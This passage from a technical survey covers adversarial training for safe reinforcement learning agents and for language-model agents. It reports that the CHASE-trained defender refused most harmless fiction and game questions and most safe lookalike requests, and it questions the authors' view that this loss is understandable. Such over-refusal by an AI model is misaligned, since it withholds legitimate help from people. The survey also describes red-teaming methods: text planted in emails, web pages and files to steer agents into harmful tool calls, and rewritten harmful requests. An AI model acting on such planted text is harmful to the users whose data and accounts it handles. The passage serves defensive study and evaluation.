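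Wang and colleagues trained a braking assistant that must neither hit the car in front nor reverse. The agent first trained for 200,000 steps without an adversary. After that, the tool S-TaLiRo searched for failures every 10 training rounds. Each search produced 10 starting conditions and acceleration patterns for the car in front, and the agent trained on those. The paper describes repeating this until no violations remain, though its pseudocode stops after a fixed number of steps.

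On 28,037 test cases from recorded German motorway traffic, the braking assistant crashed in 4.59% of cases when trained without an adversary, 2.70% when trained with a learned adversary and 0.015% when trained with the falsifier. With random traffic, the rates were 6.05%, 3.59% and 0.025%.

The learned adversary probably did worse because it got no signal until a crash happened, while the falsifier could use the margin to measure how close a run came to one. Wang and colleagues think it did worse because it looked for low reward, which isn't always dangerous. That can't be the reason here, because the braking assistant lost reward only when it crashed or reversed.

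They left adversarial cases out of the test, reasoning that any agent would earn low rewards in them. The results therefore show safer driving in ordinary traffic but give little evidence of how the agent would cope with a new adversary.

### Give task and safety separate adversaries

A single adversary with a combined objective can miss the safety problem. Suppose one false reading stops a delivery robot, giving a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. Another hides an obstacle, giving a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, and the cost budget is 1. An adversary that minimises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost chooses the first reading until $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5. But the first reading causes no cost, so the robot stays within budget and Lagrangian training never raises $\lambda$ from zero.

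One remedy, from *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, is a large fixed penalty on cost above the budget. In the example, the second reading exceeds the budget by 3, so any penalty weight above 3.33 makes the adversary choose that reading.

The dual-robustness method of Li and colleagues instead trains two adversaries and two policies together:

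- The safety adversary tries to lower the worst margin, and the safety policy tries to raise it. Between them, they identify the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the adversary does.
- In those states, the task policy seeks reward while a performance adversary tries to reduce it. The task policy may use only actions that keep the worst margin at zero or above against the safety adversary.
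- In all other states, the adversary can force a violation, so the task policy copies the safety policy.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Li and colleagues prove that both policies converge to the best possible ones. The practical version, which uses neural networks and a multiplier that varies from state to state, has no such guarantee.

The tests used a cart with a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker. On the cart, the adversary could push half as hard as the agent. Only the full method and a version without the performance adversary stayed safe in all conditions, and of those two, the full method earned considerably more reward. However, both adversaries in the test came from the method's own training, so its agent had practised against them, unlike its rivals.

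### Hand over to a safety policy near danger

Instead of making one policy do everything, engineers can leave the task policy alone and add another for emergencies. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023), in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build theirs, AdvEx-RL, from an adversary that controls the agent itself:

1. Train the adversary to cause as many safety violations as it can.
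2. Train a safety policy to act as differently from the adversary as possible, and to reach states that the adversary's critic rates as less dangerous.
3. During a run, check each action the task policy proposes. If the adversary's critic rates it above a threshold, use the safety policy's action instead.

The second step needs the critic's rating because a policy can differ from the adversary and still be unsafe. If there is a wall on the left and a ditch on the right, and the adversary always steers into the wall, a policy could differ from it by steering into the ditch.

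The threshold also has to be chosen carefully, because the critic predicts the harm that would follow if the adversary stayed in control. It can therefore give a high harm rating to any state from which a determined driver could crash. Rahman and colleagues set the threshold separately for each environment. They also assume that the adversary is optimal and that every state has a safe way out. The second assumption is false for a car already too close to a wall to stop.

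The two policies can get stuck in a loop if the safety policy backs away from an obstacle and the task policy keeps returning to it. Rahman and colleagues looked for such loops in 100,000 test runs and found none.

AdvEx-RL scored above 75% for safety and outperformed seven other methods on three navigation tasks in which another adversary altered the agent's actions. But the score is the share of the maximum run length that passes before a violation, so an agent that crashed three quarters of the way through every run would score 75%.

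### Does training for the worst case cover everything else?

Liu and colleagues argue that an agent that stays within its cost budget against the maximum-cost adversary is safe against every other adversary with the same error limit. This is true by definition if that adversary is the exact worst case.

Their results show that practical adversaries do not achieve this. The agents trained against maximum-cost errors stayed within the budget of 5 under those errors on all six tasks. Under maximum-reward errors, they exceeded it on five, though only slightly on Ant-Run. If the maximum-cost search had found the true worst case, no other errors could have pushed these agents over budget. Agents trained against maximum-reward errors did slightly better, exceeding the budget in 3 of 12 comparisons, compared with 5 for the agents trained against maximum-cost errors.

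The Ball tasks support the same conclusion. On Ball-Circle, the agent trained against the maximum-cost adversary had a cost of 25.3 when attacked with errors linked over time, but only 8.6 when attacked by the maximum-cost adversary. This is unexpected because, according to Xu and colleagues, all their adversaries had the same maximum error, so linking errors over time should only restrict the attacker.

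Even an exact worst case covers only the disturbances within its limits. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, larger errors still caused many violations in hardened agents, and training on false observations doesn't show that an agent is safe in strong winds. The worst case also changes when the agent is updated, so the result has to hold for the final policy.

### Hold back fresh adversaries for the final test

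Before retraining starts, engineers should choose whole kinds of adversary to keep out of training and use only in the final test. Testing with a new random seed for the same adversary is weak, because it will often find the same weaknesses. For example, an agent could train against maximum-cost errors and then be tested against maximum-reward errors, linked errors and a falsifier.

The same applies to recorded failures. For example, a random split of DYNASTO's highway failures would put most of their dozen or so patterns in both the training and test sets, so the agent could pass by handling near copies of its training cases. Holding back whole patterns for testing avoids this.

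After the last update, the engineers freeze the agent and train new adversaries against it from scratch. An adversary from an earlier round learned to exploit an earlier agent, so its failure to break the final one is weak evidence that the final agent is safe. The new adversaries should also vary in their settings, which is why the experiments in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) use a large population of adversary configurations. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) treats resistance to other kinds of attack as a separate question from whether its own adversary can find failures.

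The final test should also include the old failures, in case any have come back. Ordinary rollouts, sampled at natural rates, should be included too, to measure the new failure probability and how much task reward the agent lost in retraining.

If the agent fails the final test and the engineers retrain it on the results, the held-back adversaries become training adversaries. The next final test needs new adversaries, so it is sensible to keep a few in reserve.

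## Apply the method to language-model agents

Engineers can use the same steps to test a language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by writing text and calling tools such as a search engine or an email account. The main difficulty is scoring safety, because a conversation has no physical measurement such as clearance in metres. Another model usually has to judge whether the conversation was safe.

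| | Robot or vehicle | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | states and actions | requests, messages, tool calls and their results |
| Safety score | a measured margin or cost | a judge's verdict, or a check of what the tools did |
| Disturbance | forces, sensor errors, traffic | text in the user's request or in something the agent reads |
| Limits on the adversary | size or natural probability | where the text may appear and how natural it must be |
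| Retraining | on disturbances that caused failures | on requests that led to harm, paired with safe responses |

The rollout also depends on the *harness*, the software around the model that controls its input, which tools it can use and which safety checks run. *SHE* (2026) records safety and usefulness outcomes separately for each rollout and improves the agent by changing the harness instead of retraining the model.

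Harm can also come from the order of the steps. For example, an agent might open a confidential file, summarise it and email the summary to someone outside the company. Each tool call may be allowed on its own, so a score computed for each call separately would miss the leak.

### A separate cost for harmful answers

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the constrained Markov decision process to language models, treating one answer to one prompt as the whole rollout. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. One model learned a reward from the helpfulness rankings, and another learned a cost from the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

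Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because that is hard to guarantee, they limited the average cost instead and trained with a Lagrange multiplier. This cost can be negative, so very harmless answers can offset a harmful one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −0.1, which meets a limit of zero.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the model more helpful. None of the seven fixed penalty weights in the comparison balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

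Later work changed the constraint and the training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model meets its safety constraint with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer.

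### Judge the final answer or the whole record

A judge that reads only the final answer can miss an email the agent sent halfway through. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore scores the whole record of a run. A program checks for violations that show up in tool arguments, results or changes to the environment, and a language model judges those that need interpretation. The record is unsafe if the agent carried out at least one violating action. Actions that the agent only proposed, or that a safeguard blocked, don't count.

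This is the any-violation measure from earlier, applied to tool calls. The paper leaves a record out of the failure rate if the judge can't reach a verdict and no violation has been found. If the omitted records are unsafe more often than the rest, the reported rate is too low.

Reading the whole record is also harder for the judge. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,000 synthetic records, about half of them unsafe, averaging nine turns each. In some, a risk appears early but causes harm only several turns later. The best judge, GPT-5.4, detected 87.1% of the unsafe records, but only 68.5% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Newer models may do better.

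Classifiers built to screen text did far worse. LlamaGuard3-8B detected 3.8% of the unsafe records and Qwen3-Guard detected 0.4%. In *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), Qwen3Guard-4B averaged a macro-F1 of 40.8% on six sets of agent records. A classifier that labels every record safe gets about 33% on this measure if half the records are unsafe.

### Reward safe searches as well as safe answers

A score for the whole record still doesn't show which step the agent should change. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in agents that search for documents before answering. Searching made most of the models tested more harmful. On one test set, one model gave harmful answers to 1.9% of requests without search and 11.2% with it.

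Their training mixes ordinary questions, which earn a reward for a correct answer, with harmful requests. On a harmful request, an unsafe answer earns −1.5, and a safe one earns its helpfulness rating, from 1 to 4. A safe answer can be helpful by explaining the law or suggesting a safer alternative, for example. Zhan and colleagues then add a reward for each search query. Apart from an overall scale and a small penalty for bad formatting, the total is

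$$r = r_{\text{final}} + 0.01\sum_{t=1}^{n} 0.9^{\,t-1}\,v(q_t),$$

where $n$ is the number of searches, at most three, and $v(q_t)$ is 1 for a safe query and −3.5 for an unsafe one. Three unsafe queries cost only about 0.095, far less than the gap between a safe answer and an unsafe one. But the agent receives this signal at the query itself instead of at the end of the run.

The table gives results for a model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

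| Training reward | Harmful answers | Helpfulness of safe answers | Runs with a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to ordinary questions only | 52.0% | 2.56 | 68% |
| Full SafeSearch reward | 8.5% | 2.66 | 12% |
| Without the query reward | 14.5% | 2.48 | 34% |
| Without the helpfulness rating | 7.4% | 1.99 | 21% |
| Without either | 4.5% | 1.89 | 6% |

The agent trained without the query reward or the helpfulness rating was the safest, but it hardly searched and gave the least helpful answers. Adding only the query reward made it search more, because safe queries earn points, but the share of harmful answers rose from 4.5% to 7.4%. The query reward reduced harm only when combined with the helpfulness rating. The agent trained with the full reward answered ordinary questions about as accurately as the agent trained only on those questions.

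Zhan and colleagues report that SafeSearch reduces harmful answers by more than 70%. The larger model shows this reduction on every test set. But with a 3-billion-parameter model, the rate of harmful answers on the hardest set fell only from 88.6% to 48.9%, even though the safety training used requests from the same collection.

Blocking unsafe queries without retraining reduced the larger model's average only from 52.0% to 48.8%. An agent can still write a harmful answer after a series of harmless searches.

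### Partial credit for progress towards harm

An adversary also needs intermediate signals. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, test agents that read emails, web pages and files while doing a task. The adversary may place text in one of these sources, but it can't change the user's request or the model, or intervene once the run starts.

For each harmful outcome, the tester writes a reference path of $K$ tool calls that would lead to it. If the agent makes the first $M$ of these calls in order, possibly with other calls in between, the progress score is

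$$R = \frac{M}{K}.$$

An agent that makes three of five calls scores 0.6. The adversary is a language model that learns from pairs of its own attempts, with more weight on pairs that differ more in progress. A separate test checks whether the harmful outcome occurred.

On 141 held-out cases in four simulated workplaces, the method caused the harmful outcome in 41.8% of cases, averaged across workplaces, compared with 34.9% for the best earlier method. These averages weight each workplace equally, although one has 16 cases and another has 82. Weighted by the number of cases, the figures are about 29% and 25%.

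When all pairs were weighted equally, an adversary trained with partial credit for progress caused fewer harmful outcomes than one trained only on success or failure.

The progress score can also count innocent behaviour. In the travel workplace, three fixed attacks never succeeded, yet each had an average progress of 14.3%. Zhu and Yang treat such partial progress as a sign of risk, but the user's own task may have required some of the same calls. A run without adversarial text would show how much progress is normal. Agents can also reach the harmful outcome without following all the steps that the score counts. One earlier method succeeded in 19.0% of travel cases, with average progress of only 11.9%.

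Zhu and Yang defend the agent with a second model that rates the risk of each document the agent retrieves and each tool call it proposes, guided by records of earlier unsafe runs. It stops the run if either rating reaches 0.75. This reduced the adversary's success rate from 41.8% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 54.0% to 52.7%. A detector of suspicious text left a 6.4% success rate and cut ordinary task completion to 27.8%. But the adversary hadn't trained against the new defence, so these results are only weak evidence that the defence would stop one that had.

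### Train the adversary and the defender in turn

An adversary that only maximises its reward has no incentive to find other kinds of failure once one kind gives a high reward. A defender trained on hundreds of versions of that failure remains vulnerable to the others. Some earlier methods added a reward for novelty, usually measured by how much prompts differed in wording or meaning. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles et al., 2025) found that prompts could be varied by this measure while mostly falling into a few categories of harm.

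Their alternative makes old failures stop paying. It's a version of the min-max training described earlier, with these steps:

1. The adversary writes prompts and earns the probability, according to a classifier, that the defender's response is harmful. It loses reward for unnatural text.
2. After a set number of updates, the defender trains to refuse the successful prompts found so far.
3. The adversary restarts from its original weights and searches again.

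At the end, the defender trains on prompts from all rounds so that the latest ones don't dominate. Diversity levelled off after about five rounds.

Yun and colleagues tested defenders based on four small models. On average, defenders trained this way resisted 99.7% of prompts from a range of adversaries. Defenders trained with GFlowNet, an earlier method designed to sample prompts in proportion to their reward, resisted 91.0%, and those with no safety training resisted 39.6%.

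Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded against the GFlowNet-trained defender 31.28% of the time, while prompts from GFlowNet succeeded against the Active Attacks-trained defender 0.07% of the time. The paper describes this as a more than 400-fold gain, but a ratio with such a small denominator is not very informative. The extra training took about 6% more time.

Scores on six general tests barely changed. Those tests measure abilities such as knowledge and arithmetic, so they wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests.

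#### CHASE and the price of refusing

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, measured that problem. Their adversary rewrites harmful requests and earns

$$R = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}\times I,$$

where $r$ is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 otherwise, $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and convincing the response is, and $I$ rates how far it fulfils the original request. Multiplication matters because an adversary could otherwise earn points by turning a harmful request into a harmless one. A response with a first part of 0.9 and an $I$ of 0.1 earns 0.09, whereas averaging the two would give 0.5.

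The defender first trains with reinforcement learning that rewards refusals, with higher rewards for well-explained ones. This stage works poorly alone because the defender usually refuses every time or complies every time, so there are no differing responses to compare. After this stage, the defender refused 48% of the rewritten requests that had previously succeeded. A second stage trains it to imitate a mix of its best refusals and helpful answers to ordinary requests.

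The next table shows average harm scores, from 0 to 1, where a refusal scores 0. The first row covers five attack methods that the defender never trained on.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score, unseen methods | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
| Harm score, CHASE's adversary | – | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Success rate, CHASE's adversary | – | 51% | 62% | 76% |

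Harm from the unseen methods fell by 43.2% after one round and 76.0% after three. However, the defender seemed to get worse when judged by its adversary's success rate. It refused less often, but its responses contained much less harmful detail.

Training the same defender on prompts from one of the five methods cut the average harm score by only 28.6%. The defender did very well against that method but poorly against most of the others, which supports the case for diversity.

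The defender became much less useful. After the first round, its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation quality, had fallen from 7.42 to 5.50. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but complied with only 44.4% of 250 safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. It complied with only 8% of harmless questions about games and fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues consider this loss understandable because many attacks use fictional settings, though people who write fiction would probably disagree.

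### The judge's mistakes

All these results depend on judges, whose errors are the method's main weakness. SafeSearch, Active Attacks and CHASE each use the same judge or scoring system for training and for their main tests, so an agent that learned to exploit the judge's errors would look safer in both training and testing. In one test, CHASE also used a different judge, which found no successful attacks in three groups of attacks and a 27.8% success rate in a fourth.

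Some studies compare judges with people. *LPS-Bench* (2026) gave its judge safety criteria written for each case, and *AgentBoundary* (2026) asked for ratings from 0 to 3. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on answers produced by adversarial searches.

| Study | What the judge rated | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *LPS-Bench* | 210 agent records | 96.2% had the same verdict |
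| *AgentBoundary* | risk of tool calls | 96.7% were within one point |
| Dai and colleagues | safety of single answers | 85.8% had the same label |
| Markasserithodi and colleagues | whether 100 responses fulfilled the request | correlation of 0.84 |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | answers from adversarial searches | slightly better than chance |

The highest figures come from lenient comparisons. LPS-Bench left out the six records on which its two human reviewers disagreed. On AgentBoundary's scale, a judge that always answered 1 would be within one point of every human rating except a 3.

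High agreement can also mean little when nearly all cases have the same label. If two judges each randomly mark 95% of responses as failures, they agree 90.5% of the time. *AdversaBench* (2026) therefore reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and would be zero in this example. It uses three judges, with a fourth to break ties.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had called harmful. People agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages). Because the sample contains only answers that the judge flagged, it is a hard test for the other judges and can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. It is still relevant to a search for failures, because flagged answers are what an adversary reports as successes.

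Repeated attempts make false alarms almost inevitable. Some searches make up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, a search with 10,000 attempts has a better than 99.99% chance of reporting at least one success against an agent that never does anything harmful.

The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request and multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm. If the reported rate is 60% and people confirm half of a sample of flagged answers, the corrected rate is 30%. The precision has to be measured with the same adversary and agent, because the judge's accuracy varied with both. As with any learned score, people should also label some of the answers the judge did not flag.
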